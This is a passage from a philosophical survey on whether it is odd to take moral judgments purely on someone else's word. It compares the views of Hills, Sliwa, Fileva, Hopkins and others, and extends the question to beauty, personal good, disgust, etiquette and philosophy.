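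This explanation fits well with the cases of deference that trouble nobody. Four-year-old Cynthia cannot yet be expected to understand much about property, and the drunk man will understand in the morning why he should apologize. The man who asks about Nazi officials already understands why atrocities are wrong and lacks only historical facts. Deference about tax is different because few people think worse of someone who files a correct return without knowing the rationale for the rules.

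Sliwa objects that testimony can give people understanding. If I tell you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you may then see why it is wrong. Fileva answers that once you see why, your belief rests on your own grasp of the reasons rather than on my word. This seems right, but it weakens Hills's case against deference, since Eleanor can take her friend's word now and still think about animals later.

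Sliwa's other objection concerns moral worth. Sam sees a child drowning and cannot decide whether a rescue is worth ruining his expensive suit, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. His rescue may not be fully worthy, but Sliwa attributes this to his ignorance, not to the phone call. If he had trusted his own judgment while believing his friend's was better, he would have risked the child's life. She compares him to a poor swimmer who calls on someone else to jump in. It would be odd to worry whether the swimmer gets full moral credit. This is convincing about Sam, who has no time to become a better person before the child drowns, but Hills can still object that Eleanor has plenty of time and is wasting it.

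*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers two cases in which deferring makes no difference to how much you end up understanding. In one, a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of any deliberation as soon as you decide. In the other, you will discuss the question thoroughly with a panel of excellent moral philosophers after you decide. Davia and Palmira find deference suspicious in both cases, so they conclude that the loss of understanding cannot be the reason. But someone who deliberates before the surgery at least decides for the right reasons, even if she later forgets them, so Hills can still find something missing in someone who defers instead. The panel case is a better counterexample, although expecting the discussion may well make deference seem more like a provisional guess.

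Davia and Palmira also argue that any duty to seek moral understanding is imperfect, like the duty to develop one's talents. A person can fulfill such a duty without taking every opportunity to seek understanding. Someone who has devoted her life to moral philosophy has surely done enough, yet they think her deferring on some question would still be suspicious. Hills could reply that each action must be done for the right reasons to be morally worthy, so past reflection on other questions does not make an action based on deference worthy.

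Fletcher accepts that Hills's explanation is partly right but thinks it doesn't account for how odd and rare pure and direct moral deference is. To explain its rarity, Hills would have to say that most people know, at least implicitly, that deferring undermines understanding and moral worth, and that they care enough about these to avoid it. Fletcher finds this implausible. People neglect their moral development in other ways, such as putting off difficult conversations or giving to charity to impress their colleagues, and nobody finds this surprising. If deferring were only another way of neglecting one's character, it should be about as common as these and no more surprising.

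A hearer can usually guess at a speaker's reasons, and so seldom has to rely on the verdict alone. This makes it hard to say how rare pure deference is, and may explain its rarity as much as any reluctance to defer does. Still, Hills has explained why Eleanor should think for herself, and people who hear about her often react as though they cannot quite believe that she has adopted the view at all.

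### Hopkins's requirement

Hills's reasons apply most directly to judgments that people act on. The man whose colleague mentions her cousin's immoral deed will probably never do anything about it, but some people are uneasy about his judgment too. Hopkins proposes a norm, the Requirement, that covers this case because it governs belief directly. Under it, a person has no right to a moral belief unless she grasps the grounds for it. Blanchard notes that Philip Nickel defends something similar, called the Recognition Requirement.

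An unusability pessimist needs this kind of norm. The hearer may be in a position to know from his colleague that the cousin acted wrongly, but he has no idea what she did, so he should not take up the belief. The man who changes his mind about the death penalty knows all the relevant facts but does not see how they make the punishment wrong, so he should not take up his new belief either. The Requirement also explains why "It's wrong. Ruth told me" sounds so strange, because the speaker claims a view and then admits that he lacks what would entitle him to it.

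Fileva objects to explanations of the unease that appeal to moral understanding. People often rely on moral intuitions whose grounds they cannot identify. Most think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man into its path to save the five. Philosophers have struggled for decades to explain the difference, but few conclude that people have no right to these judgments in the meantime.

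Hopkins might say that people can grasp a ground without being able to state it, as native speakers recognize an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule it breaks. On this reading, a person grasps the grounds of her judgment if it responds to the features that make the act wrong. But if Eleanor's friend is reliable, the friend's judgment responds to those features and Eleanor's responds to her friend's, so Eleanor would count as grasping the grounds too. To avoid this result, Hopkins has to require that Eleanor's own sensibility respond to the features. Fileva thinks people do require this. They let someone rely on her own understanding or feelings, even when these are poor, but object when she relies on somebody else's. A requirement to grasp the grounds does not explain why they treat the two cases differently.

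### Deferring to an equal

In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira think that the fault in pure moral deference is an ordinary error in handling evidence. They use Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers, on which two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Suppose John believes that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie says so. If this is pure deference, she knows no more of the non-moral facts than he does, and he reasons as well as she does. Davia and Palmira conclude that the two are peers, and that John should not simply replace his judgment with Stephanie's, since she is no better placed to judge.

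They support this with philosophers' views on disagreement between peers. Suppose John is 20 percent confident that eating meat is permissible, and Stephanie, his peer, is 80 percent confident. Some philosophers would let John stay at 20 percent, others would have him split the difference and move to 50, and others would have him suspend judgment. Nobody says he should move to 80, which would be complete deference. The same would be true of two equally good meteorologists with the same data, so this is not a problem for realism.

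This leaves the case in which John had no opinion because he had never considered the question. Davia and Palmira say that he is then unfamiliar with the evidence, so Stephanie, as his peer, is unfamiliar with it too, and nobody should rely on a person without evidence. But John may know as many facts about farming as Stephanie does and never have asked what follows from them, while she has thought about it for years. She is then not his peer on Kelly's definition, because she is more familiar with the arguments. Yet his deference is still pure as long as she knows no more of the non-moral facts than he does and he is not impaired.

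A similar problem arises for deference to wiser people. McGrath's vegetarian husband trusts his wife's moral judgment more than his own. Even if we add that she has turned out to be right in most of their past disagreements, people who were uneasy about him before will probably remain so. Davia and Palmira argue for treating such couples as equals, but their argument is about what a critic who uses the unease against realism may assume. The critic can't say that the wife has better access to irreducibly moral facts, because that would concede that morality is objective, or that she merely has different preferences that bear on the answer, because that would assume that it isn't. This may be a fair objection to the critic's argument, but most people who find the husband odd aren't arguing about realism, and they are free to believe that his wife is the better judge.

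The explanation is also less neutral between metaethical views than it looks. Davia and Palmira say that it is directly available to realists who reduce moral properties to non-moral ones, and to Kantian constructivists, because both can accept that the non-moral facts are all the evidence there is. A realist who believes in irreducible moral facts has to add a controversial claim about how people know them, such as that everyone with the same non-moral information and equally good faculties has equal access to the moral facts.

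McGrath has suggested another epistemic explanation, which is that people have trouble identifying moral experts. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but there seems to be no way to check a moral verdict without relying on one's own moral judgments. Sliwa replies that people cannot independently check their own moral judgments either, so the lack of an independent check gives them no reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. She adds that people accept eyewitness reports even though they cannot check another person's eyesight without using some of their own senses.

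### What moral deference does to other people

Fileva thinks that all these explanations, along with Julia Driver's appeal to autonomy and Robert Howell's appeal to virtue, go wrong by looking at one believer at a time. Someone who follows a gut feeling she can't explain is not judging as a wise or fully self-governing person would, yet people rarely mind. Fileva thinks they object to deference because they expect everyone to take part in what she calls collective moral governance. On this view, a community finds out what is right by consulting everyone's "moral compass", which includes feelings as well as arguments, so each adult has a duty to use her own. In physics, by contrast, nobody thinks that asking everyone would help, so people leave the subject to physicists.

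One of Fileva's examples shows how her explanation differs from Hopkins's. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the disguised king tells his soldiers that his cause is just. Williams answers, "That's more than we know," and Bates adds that they need only know that they are the king's subjects. Both men will fight, but neither adopts the king's verdict on the war. They comply with the Requirement, since they form no belief without grasping its grounds. But on Fileva's view they are still not doing their part, which is to judge the war for themselves and object if they find it unjust.

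Others find similar costs in moral deference. According to Blanchard, Hazlett appeals to diversity and dialogue, two social goods that people secure by resisting deference in moral and some other matters. If everyone in a town takes the mayor's word about how to treat newcomers, there will be only one opinion on the subject and nothing to discuss. Hyun, building on earlier realist explanations, argues that many people are uncomfortable with moral deference because it is both bad for society and unfair.

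The charge of unfairness can explain the unease even though one person's deference hardly ever does noticeable harm. If a single resident of the town copies her neighbor's views, the town's debates will go on much as before. One person who avoids a small tax also does little noticeable harm, but people still object because he enjoys what others pay for. Similarly, someone who never thinks about moral questions benefits from a moral culture that other people's thinking maintains. The charge also fits the exceptions, since nobody expects small children to contribute or the drunk man to do his share that evening.

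Fileva also makes a claim about truth. She thinks that a community has a better chance of reaching moral truth if its members are in the habit of judging for themselves, even though a particular person may sometimes do better by deferring. A simple calculation shows how this could be so. If three people each have a 0.7 chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right with a probability of

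0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If two of them copy the third, the probability falls to 0.7. But the result depends on their being about equally reliable. If one of them is right with a probability of 0.9 and the others with a probability of only 0.6, the majority will be right with a probability of

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792,

so the group would do better to follow its best judge. It would take about forty people with a reliability of 0.6 before their majority was right as often as she is. They would also have to judge independently, and people who grow up in the same society tend to share its moral blind spots, as free people in slaveholding societies often did. So widespread deference does not always make a community's judgments worse. Fileva's case is strongest if nobody is greatly superior to everyone else across the whole of morality, or if people cannot agree on who is.

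The social explanations also do not seem to match what people find strange. When a man goes back to his hotel because a friend says that watching boxing is wrong, observers are more likely to find him peculiar than to resent him as they would a free rider. Fileva could reply that people learn to discourage deference without thinking about why, just as they can dislike queue-jumping without thinking about what queues are for. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to test whether collective governance or something else explains the reaction.

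Cultural differences provide some evidence for her view. She points out that traditional moralities built on custom and respect for elders often encourage deference, as do some religious ones, and that the political philosopher John Kekes defends moral authorities on the model of medical authorities. If the unease comes from how a community divides up moral reasoning, it should be weaker in communities that divide it differently. McGrath's guess that the unease is mainly a modern Western attitude fits this prediction, though the evidence for that guess is anecdotal.

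### Whether the norm favors either side

If some such norm explains the unease, the unease probably does not bear on realism at all. Blanchard replied to McGrath that realism implies only that moral deference is epistemically appropriate, whereas the unease concerns a moral fault. He supported the first point with five claims that might lead a realist to expect deference to be appropriate: moral facts are objective, they do not depend on anyone's attitudes, people can state them in ordinary assertions, some people are more reliable about them than others, and humanity is gradually getting better at recognizing them. Each claim bears on whether a person who defers is likely to reach the truth, but none implies that she is behaving as she should in other respects.

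Blanchard answers the objection that a lack of moral understanding is an epistemic fault by appealing to why people ought to have such understanding. Hills herself says that the reasons to avoid deferring are "practical reasons, not epistemic ones". Eleanor may have found an excellent way to learn whether eating meat is wrong and still have failed to relate to animals as a good person would. Blanchard accepts that moral and epistemic demands can then conflict, as they do when someone could save a life by acquiring a false belief. He thinks this might trouble Kantians, who tie morality closely to rationality, but not realists as such.

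His argument covers some explanations less well than others. Hopkins leaves open whether the further norm that pessimists need is epistemic. If the Requirement is epistemic and applies only to morality, a realist would have to explain why moral facts are subject to it. The norm against deferring completely to a peer is also epistemic, but it poses no such problem for realists because it applies to every subject.

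An expressivist can also accept all these norms. A realist who says that adults ought to think moral questions through for themselves takes herself to state a moral truth, while an expressivist who says it expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of adults who do not bother to think. Both will be uneasy about Eleanor. Fletcher acknowledges in a note that noncognitivists can adopt the understanding explanation or a similar one. If people are uneasy because they accept such a norm, the unease is equally likely whether realism or expressivism is true, so it does not support one over the other.

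The expressivist may answer that someone still has to explain why people accept such a norm about morality and not about chemistry, and he may think he can explain this better than a realist can. On his view, a moral judgment is a commitment about what to do or how to feel. People have good reason to want one another to work out such commitments for themselves, since a person who can't see the point of a commitment is likely to drop it when it becomes hard to keep. A realist has to explain why people would discourage a good way of learning important truths. If expressivism gives us more reason to expect the norm than realism does, then the unease still supports expressivism.

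This reply conflates two things that might need explaining. One is why the norm is correct, if it is. Explaining that requires a moral argument, and a realist can use the same one as the expressivist. She also believes that moral judgments guide what people do, even if she explains this differently, and she can agree that secondhand resolutions tend not to last. It is also unsurprising that people sometimes care about more than getting the right answer. A woman may reasonably mind that her husband had his assistant choose her birthday present, even if it is better than what he would have found himself. Her objection doesn't suggest that there are no facts about which presents she would like.

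Why people in fact accept the norm against pure moral deference is a separate question, for historians and psychologists. Cultural differences count against the expressivist's answer. People in societies that encourage deference to elders presumably make the same kind of moral judgments as everyone else, so if the nature of those judgments led people to adopt the norm, these societies should have adopted it too. Expressivism also gives no clear reason to expect this norm rather than its opposite. An expressivist who follows Stevenson might expect people to encourage deference, since having everyone obey the same elder is a quick way to bring attitudes into agreement. A quasi-realist who speaks of moral knowledge must explain, as the realist must, why people discourage a good way of getting it. The expressivist's reply might still make his theory slightly more probable, but he would need evidence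 that the norm appears wherever people make moral judgments, and what little evidence there is suggests that it doesn't.

### Optimists who deny the asymmetry

There may be no special norm against moral deference to explain. Sliwa argues that nothing is wrong with relying on moral testimony as such. In one of her cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and both families have offered money. Tom's family is richer, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask them for more. They know his parents would gladly pay, so their question is not about anyone's reaction. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust and accept her answer, which seems sensible.

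Hills would call this taking advice, which she distinguishes from deferring to testimony. A person who takes advice uses it to guide her own reflection and decides for herself whether to accept it. Sliwa answers that Tom and Sara are right not to reflect further, because they stand to gain if the request is fair and more thought might only help them rationalize what they want. She adds that people who rely on ordinary testimony do not accept it uncritically either. If a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, any sensible patient would question the recommendation.

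Sliwa traces the cases that do seem disturbing to three problems that can arise whether or not the question is moral. The first is ignorance of something obvious. It is alarming that Sam doesn't know whether a child's life matters more than his suit, but since he doesn't, phoning a friend is the best thing he can do. It is just as alarming when a sexist named Mark, surrounded by evidence that women are as intelligent as men, has to ask a friend whether they are. The second is controversy. If Eleanor had asked a different reliable friend about meat, she might have formed the opposite view. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet would be equally foolish to believe whichever expert he happened to ask while the experts still disagreed. The third is deferring for bad reasons. A woman may consult her mother about every hard moral choice so that she can blame her mother later, and a scientist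 may let his lab partner interpret all the data so that he can blame his partner.

These factors probably account for much of the unease. Fileva suggests that they leave Sliwa with a dilemma. If deferring about an obvious question shows ignorance, and deferring about a controversial one is unreliable, it is unclear when an adult may defer at all. But many questions, such as whether Tom and Sara may ask for more money, are neither obvious nor a matter of public debate.

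Fileva's example of a restaurant bill is a harder case for Sliwa. It is fine to let a friend work out the tip because one can't be bothered, provided that one could do it oneself. People are less comfortable with someone who lets a friend settle a moral question merely for convenience. To test this with Sliwa's own example, suppose that Tom and Sara have all the money they need and are only asking on behalf of a cousin in the same situation. They could easily think about whether the request would be fair, but they want to watch a film, so they ask a friend and pass on her answer. Nobody would mind if they had asked her how many tables the cousin needed, but leaving the question of fairness to her seems a little lazy. If that reaction is common, some asymmetry between moral and non-moral deference remains even without ignorance, controversy or bad motives, though the reaction is much milder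 than the one to Eleanor.

Moderate pessimists need only a mild asymmetry. Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, which a good reason to defer can overcome. Such reasons include bias and a friend's greater experience, and David Enoch adds the risk of doing something seriously wrong. Max Lewis also defends a moderate pessimism. A moderate pessimist can agree with Sliwa about all her unproblematic cases and still hold that there is a presumption against deference, just as someone can accept breaking a promise to save a life without concluding that promises count for nothing.

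Moderate pessimism risks becoming impossible to refute, since a pessimist can respond to any harmless case of deference by saying that something outweighed the presumption against it. A person who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes someone an explanation, which is independent evidence that the promise carried weight. If the presumption against moral deference is real, there should be similar evidence for it. Perhaps Tom and Sara, having sensibly taken their friend's word, ought to try at some point to see why the request was or was not fair. Sliwa might say the same of a trainee radiologist who asks her supervisor about an X-ray, in which case morality would not be special. But the patient whose X-ray it is has no such obligation and can take the doctor's word without ever thinking about radiology again. The moderate pessimist has to show that every adult has an obligation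 to understand moral matters, as the trainee has to understand radiology.

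## Deference about beauty, personal good, etiquette and other matters

If moral deference seems odd because moral judgments involve attitudes, deference should also seem odd on any other subject where people's judgments involve attitudes. On other subjects it should seem fine, unless there is a separate reason for it to seem odd. The norms that Hills and Fileva propose don't imply this, because they concern moral worth and moral governance and have no obvious bearing on paintings or holidays. Beauty is the obvious place to test the prediction, because philosophers have objected to taking judgments of beauty on trust since at least the eighteenth century.

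### Beauty and first-hand experience

Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man does not find a building or a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him agree inwardly. He may pretend to like it so that people will not think he lacks taste, but he cannot base an aesthetic judgment on their praise. Fletcher connects this with Kant's view that a judgment of beauty can rest only on a particular kind of pleasure in the object, which other people's praise does not give the man. Fletcher similarly claims that moral sentiments are hard to form on testimony.

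The best-known formulation of this idea is Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, from 1980. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience of their objects, and that one person cannot pass them on to another "except within very narrow limits". Wollheim contrasted aesthetic judgments with moral ones in this respect, so he would presumably have rejected Fletcher's parallel.

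It is hard to say how much experience the principle should require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) notes that a good photograph of a building is often enough to judge it by. Some critics also offer conceptual art as a counterexample, presumably because a person can appreciate the idea behind such a work without seeing it. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli 2023) defends the principle against such cases. Fletcher suggests that people need enough acquaintance to have the relevant feeling. He also notes that the principle does not cover a man who stands in front of a painting, feels nothing, and accepts a critic's word that it is beautiful. This man is fully acquainted with the painting, yet his deference seems at least as odd as deference by someone who has never seen it. He resembles the man who knows all about the death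 penalty and changes his mind on a friend's word.

Hopkins is a pessimist about beauty as well as morality. In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, he considers a version of the acquaintance principle as the norm that stops people from using aesthetic knowledge available from others. Another candidate is an aesthetic counterpart of his Requirement, under which a person has no right to believe that a painting is beautiful unless she grasps what makes it so. Fletcher objects that the Requirement is too close to what it is meant to explain, since it doesn't tell us why people need to grasp the grounds of a judgment about beauty or wrongness but not of one about where the stadium is. He thinks this is because a person who does not know the grounds usually lacks the feeling.

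Optimists about aesthetic testimony reply that people rely on it all the time. They choose films from reviews, and explain their choice by saying they believe the film is good. Some pessimists treat this as a special case, since a person has to choose somehow and hasn't yet seen the film. According to the encyclopedia, Aaron Meskin thinks people are right to be cautious about aesthetic testimony, but only because those who offer it are often snobbish or poorly informed. On his view, no special norm is needed to explain this caution, because it is the same caution people should have about any unreliable witness. Jon Robson, another optimist, appeals to contextualism, the view that how much evidence a person needs to count as knowing something depends on who is attributing the knowledge. According to a review of his book *Aesthetic Testimony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he uses this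 to explain why forming aesthetic beliefs from testimony can seem questionable even though optimism is correct.

The two sides may also mean different things by "aesthetic judgment", which can refer either to appreciating a painting or to believing that it is beautiful. Almost everyone agrees that a critic's bare verdict cannot supply the appreciation, but it is much less clear why a reliable critic's word should not be enough for the belief. Expressivists cannot simply accept both points, because they usually hold that the belief consists in an attitude like appreciation.

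### Praising a film one has not seen

"It's a beautiful film, though I haven't seen it" sounds wrong. In *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, Ninan (2014) discusses why sentences with words like "tasty" and "beautiful" suggest that the speaker has first-hand experience. He calls this the acquaintance inference.

Praising a film suggests that the speaker has seen it, but she cannot cancel this suggestion as she could most things that speakers imply without saying. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" implies that she is not coming, but she can cancel the implication by adding "but I'll come anyway". Adding "though I haven't seen it" to praise of a film only makes the remark odd. The suggestion is not an ordinary presupposition either, because it disappears in an if-clause. "If Julia has quit smoking, nobody in our group smokes anymore" still takes for granted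 that Julia used to smoke, but "If the film is beautiful, we should go" does not suggest that the speaker has seen it.

Ninan's 2014 explanation relied on the assumptions that people should assert only what they know and that nobody can know a film is beautiful without seeing it. If so, someone who calls a film beautiful and adds that she has not seen it admits that she is asserting something she does not know.

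Franzén (2018), in *Aesthetic Evaluation and First-Hand Experience*, objects to the view that knowledge of beauty requires experience. Franzén finds nothing odd about "I'm certain that the novel is wonderful, but I haven't read it", though the speaker should not be certain if nobody could know that a novel is wonderful without reading it. Franzén also asks why beauty should differ from other properties, since one can know that a car is black without having seen it, or that arsenic is poisonous without having tasted it. Even if "tasty" means only "disposed to give me pleasure", that would not explain why experience is required, because people know that vases are fragile without breaking them.

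Franzén's own explanation is expressivist. A person who apologizes expresses regret, and the apology is insincere if she has none. Similarly, Franzén argues, a person who calls a film beautiful expresses an affective state such as appreciation, which she cannot have without experiencing the film. This would explain why "I love this novel, though I've never read it" sounds as odd as calling a film beautiful without having seen it, although the speaker is talking about her own attitude and not calling anything beautiful. It would also explain why "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds odd.

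Willer and Kennedy give a similar explanation in *Assertion, Expression, Experience* (2019), and Ninan has since moved in this direction. He discussed problems for his earlier approach in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste* (2020), and in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* he defends a "lightweight" expressivism, which he says is compatible with relativism and several other views about truth. There is some reason to doubt that the inference always comes from attitudes, because "The wine smells of pears, though I haven't smelled it" is strange too, and a person can report a smell of pears without liking or disliking it.

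Unlike its aesthetic counterpart, the moral sentence "The bombing was wrong, though I didn't see it" sounds ordinary. Franzén's approach can accommodate this, because people can be indignant about a bombing they have only read about. A closer moral counterpart would be "What her cousin did was wrong, though I have no idea what it was". This sounds a little strange, and so does "I resent what her cousin did, though I have no idea what it was". So beauty and morality may be parallel, if moral sentiments require some idea of what happened where aesthetic ones require experience.

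However, Franzén thinks the same evidence is a problem for contemporary expressivists. Gibbard, for example, says that he genuinely believes that pain is bad, and that expressivism explains what this belief consists in. On the usual version of this view, the belief that a film is beautiful is the state a person expresses by calling it beautiful. But she has to see the film to appreciate it, and she can believe that it is beautiful without seeing it, so the belief and the appreciation seem to be different states. The hearer who believes that the cousin acted wrongly but feels nothing about it raises the same problem for an expressivist who identifies moral judgments with sentiments.

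An expressivist might answer that a belief about beauty is a disposition, as Hengst says of moral belief, so that someone who believes a film is beautiful is disposed to appreciate it on seeing it. But a woman with no ear for music can believe on the critics' word that a string quartet is beautiful while being sure that she won't appreciate it when she hears it, so she can have the belief without the disposition.

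This result helps Robson. In *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics* (2015), he opposes the argument that people should not believe on testimony alone that *Guernica* is harrowing, since they cannot properly assert it on that basis. If Franzén is right, the assertion is improper because the speaker expresses a feeling she does not have, and this is no objection to the belief.

### A person's own good

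Fletcher extends his explanation to prudential judgments, or judgments about what is good for a person. One objection is that people defer to doctors about their own good every day. Fletcher replies that such advice usually concerns means. A patient who takes a pill on her doctor's advice already wants to be healthy and learns only how to achieve this. The same is true of most advice about which holiday to take or whether to join a gym. Such advice resembles impure moral testimony, because the hearer takes only ordinary facts from the adviser and relies on her own values.

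A better test is a question about what to value. Suppose a runner wonders whether she would be better off giving up some athletic achievement for somewhat better health. She knows how training affects her body and how much longer she might live without it, and she accepts her doctor's view that health matters more. Or suppose someone comes to believe, on a friend's word, that knowledge is not good for him for its own sake. Fletcher finds both cases puzzling. He suggests that prudential judgments are judgments about what it is correct to value, and that people cannot easily start valuing something because someone tells them to. If the runner still cares more about her races than her health, her new judgment conflicts with what she cares about.

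He also uses these cases against Hills's explanation of the unease, which relies partly on moral worth. He doubts that prudential worth exists, or that it would matter enough to make the runner's deference seem odd. Hills also argues that aesthetic virtue requires grasping why a work is good or bad. According to the encyclopedia, appeals to understanding can link pessimism about beauty with pessimism about morality more easily than the acquaintance principle can.

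Another possible explanation of why the runner seems odd is that she is the best judge of what matters to her, so asking her doctor is a little like asking him whether she is hungry. Fletcher mentions an objection of this kind in a note but does not pursue it. To test it, suppose she asks the doctor whether her brother, also a runner, would be better off giving up some races for his health, and again accepts the answer. If she and the doctor know him equally well, this still seems somewhat odd, but less so than when she asks about herself. So Fletcher may be right about part of the reaction, but the rest is probably due to her asking about her own life.

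Another explanation, which the encyclopedia attributes to Felix Bräuer, is that people resist aesthetic deference because they want to live authentically, without imitating anyone else. If they want this when choosing music, they presumably want it even more when deciding what to live for. This would explain the runner's case without any claim about how easily she can change her feelings.

### The disgusting, the lovable and the shameful

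Fletcher's explanation also predicts that it will seem odd to defer to others about what is desirable, lovable, sexy, revolting, disgusting or shameful, because someone's word alone is unlikely to produce desire, love, lust, disgust or shame. He thinks this prediction is correct.

The claim that deference is odd seems right about "lovable". If a woman says her sister's new baby is lovable and, when asked how she knows, answers "Ruth told me", she sounds as if she is joking. "Disgusting" is less clear. If Ruth says the canteen's soup is disgusting, her colleagues will believe her and order something else, and nobody will think this strange. It would be strange only if one of them said the soup was disgusting without tasting it or naming Ruth. This fits Franzén's distinction between asserting and believing better than it fits the claim that deference itself is odd.

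The soup and baby cases also differ in what people want from the judgment. Ruth's colleagues only want to avoid a bad lunch. The woman has little use for the belief that the baby is lovable unless she will feel some affection for it. People may therefore object less to the missing feeling when the belief alone is useful in practice, as when someone chooses a film from reviews.

"Shameful" is a weak independent test, because people usually consider what they call shameful morally wrong too. If a man accepts on a friend's word that it was shameful to leave his father's funeral early, any oddness in his deference may come from the moral judgment.

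### Word meaning, knowledge, etiquette and fashion

Fletcher considers the simpler suggestion that deference is odd about everything normative, that is, everything that involves standards of correctness. He rejects it because deference seems normal about two apparently normative matters, the meanings of words and who knows what. It is normal to say "'Soñoliento' means sleepy. Ruth told me" or "Hilary knows a lot about economics. Ruth told me." Philosophers disagree about whether such claims are normative. If they are, Fletcher can still explain why deference about them seems fine, since they are not closely connected to any feeling a person might lack.

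These examples are more awkward for philosophers who are expressivists about meaning or knowledge. A quasi-realist may say that calling someone knowledgeable is partly endorsing the way she forms her beliefs. If so, judging that Hilary knows a lot about economics involves an attitude, yet people readily accept that judgment on Ruth's word. Fletcher remarks in a note that such an expressivist might argue that deference about these matters is odd too, but this seems unpromising. The expressivist could more plausibly say that only some attitudes are hard to adopt on testimony, and that endorsement is not one of them. But then the expressivist has to explain why moral judgments involve the difficult kind of attitude.

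Hyun offers two further cases against the constructivist explanation of the unease. In one, he is dressing for a dinner party and wonders whether a brown jacket would be unfashionable with the rest of his clothes. His wife says it would, and he takes her word for it. In the other, he has to send a work email that night and is unsure whether it would be impolite to open with the recipient's first name. A friend says it would, and he accepts this. Hyun stipulates that neither adviser knows more of the relevant empirical facts than he does, and that he is not impaired, but his deference does not seem odd in either case.

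Both judgments may be possible without any particular attitude, even though people disapprove of rudeness and dislike unfashionable clothes. Someone can judge that a form of address is impolite just by knowing the local custom, and a rebel can proudly call his own jacket unfashionable. If so, Hyun's friend and wife are telling him about social facts, and he need not feel anything as a result. Fletcher treats etiquette this way and does not count it as normative in his sense.

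This reading also casts doubt on the stipulation in Hyun's case. What counts as impolite in an industry depends largely on how people there react to different ways of being addressed. If Hyun and his friend know this equally well, it is hard to see what the friend could tell him, apart from how to weigh the facts. The cases probably seem ordinary because readers assume that the friend knows more about the custom. To remove that assumption, suppose both men know that everyone in the industry uses first names and nobody minds. The friend says that using first names is disrespectful anyway, and Hyun believes him. This case is closer to pure moral deference, and it seems correspondingly odder.

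If the prediction is right, deference should also not seem odd where no attitude is involved. Some exceptions are easy to explain. For example, it is odd to ask someone else whether one has a hand because one already has excellent evidence. Philosophy is a harder exception. Allen argues in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?* that we should not. A student who believes that numbers exist solely because her professor says so does seem to have missed the point of the subject, yet her belief does not appear to involve being for or against anything. Allen suggests that such deference might seem odd because philosophy does not aim at truth. Whether or not he is right, the example shows that deference can seem odd for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and moral questions are often philosophical ones.

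The table shows how well the prediction holds in each case. "Yes" in the middle column means the judgment plausibly involves an attitude that a hearer might lack.

| Subject of the judgment | Does it involve an attitude? | Does pure deference seem odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong | Yes, according to expressivists and some realists | Yes, to many people |
| Beauty | Yes | Yes, but less so when choosing a film |
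| What is ultimately good for oneself | Yes, if it concerns what to value | Yes, perhaps partly because it is one's own life |
| Lovable | Yes | Yes |
| Disgusting | Yes | Odd to assert, but easy to believe |
| Shameful | Yes | Yes, perhaps because it is partly a moral matter |
| Etiquette and fashion | Not if it only concerns custom | No |
| Word meaning and who knows what | Only if expressivists about these subjects are right | No |
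| Philosophical claims, such as that numbers exist | Apparently not | Yes, to some philosophers |

The pattern mostly fits the prediction, but the middle column is not independent of the theory. Fletcher chose "lovable" and "disgusting" because they name feelings, and one could easily decide that etiquette involves no attitude after noticing that deference about it seems fine. For a stricter test, researchers could ask one group of people which judgments they would doubt someone held if he felt nothing, ask another group which judgments seem odd when based on testimony, and compare the answers.

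### Where moral and aesthetic judgments differ

Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, warns against explanations that unify the two problems by overlooking what is specific to each. One difference is that a person usually has to experience a painting to judge it, but can judge an act from a good description. This affects what can acceptably replace experience. Kant thought that nobody could prove a poem beautiful from rules, so an argument would be no better a basis for judging it than the praise of a hundred people. In ethics, people who are uneasy about testimony usually accept arguments. If someone concludes that eating fish is wrong because fish feel pain, nobody objects that she has never watched a fish die. An explanation of the moral unease therefore has to show why reasoning is acceptable and testimony is not. Fletcher can say that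 the reasoning gives a person something to be indignant about, but a parallel argument about a poem might give a reader plenty of reasons to admire it without making him feel any admiration.

More is also at stake in moral judgments. According to the encyclopedia, C. Thi Nguyen holds that people value aesthetic judgment mainly for the activity of forming it, and less for getting the answer right. He compares a person who defers about art to a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line. The comparison works because reaching the finish line hardly matters unless the runner runs there. But when a family has to decide whether to withdraw a dying relative's treatment, getting the answer right matters a great deal, so deferring can be sensible, just as a taxi is for someone who urgently needs to arrive. If Nguyen has explained why aesthetic deference seems odd, his explanation does not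 easily apply to moral deference.

People also expect more agreement on some questions than on others. If one person likes olives and another does not, neither needs to be mistaken. Many people think the same about films, and the encyclopedia suggests that this may be one reason they give aesthetic testimony little weight. On this view, a person learns little from a stranger's praise about whether she will like a film, though she may learn a lot from the praise of a friend who shares her taste. But someone who thinks slavery was wrong whatever its defenders felt does not regard the question as a matter of taste, so she cannot dismiss another person's verdict on those grounds.

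These differences weaken the parallel as evidence of a common source, because each reaction has plausible explanations of its own, and a philosopher who accepts those has less need for a shared explanation. A common source is still possible, since two kinds of deference can seem odd partly for the same reason and partly for different ones.

### Expressivism and realism about fitting sentiments

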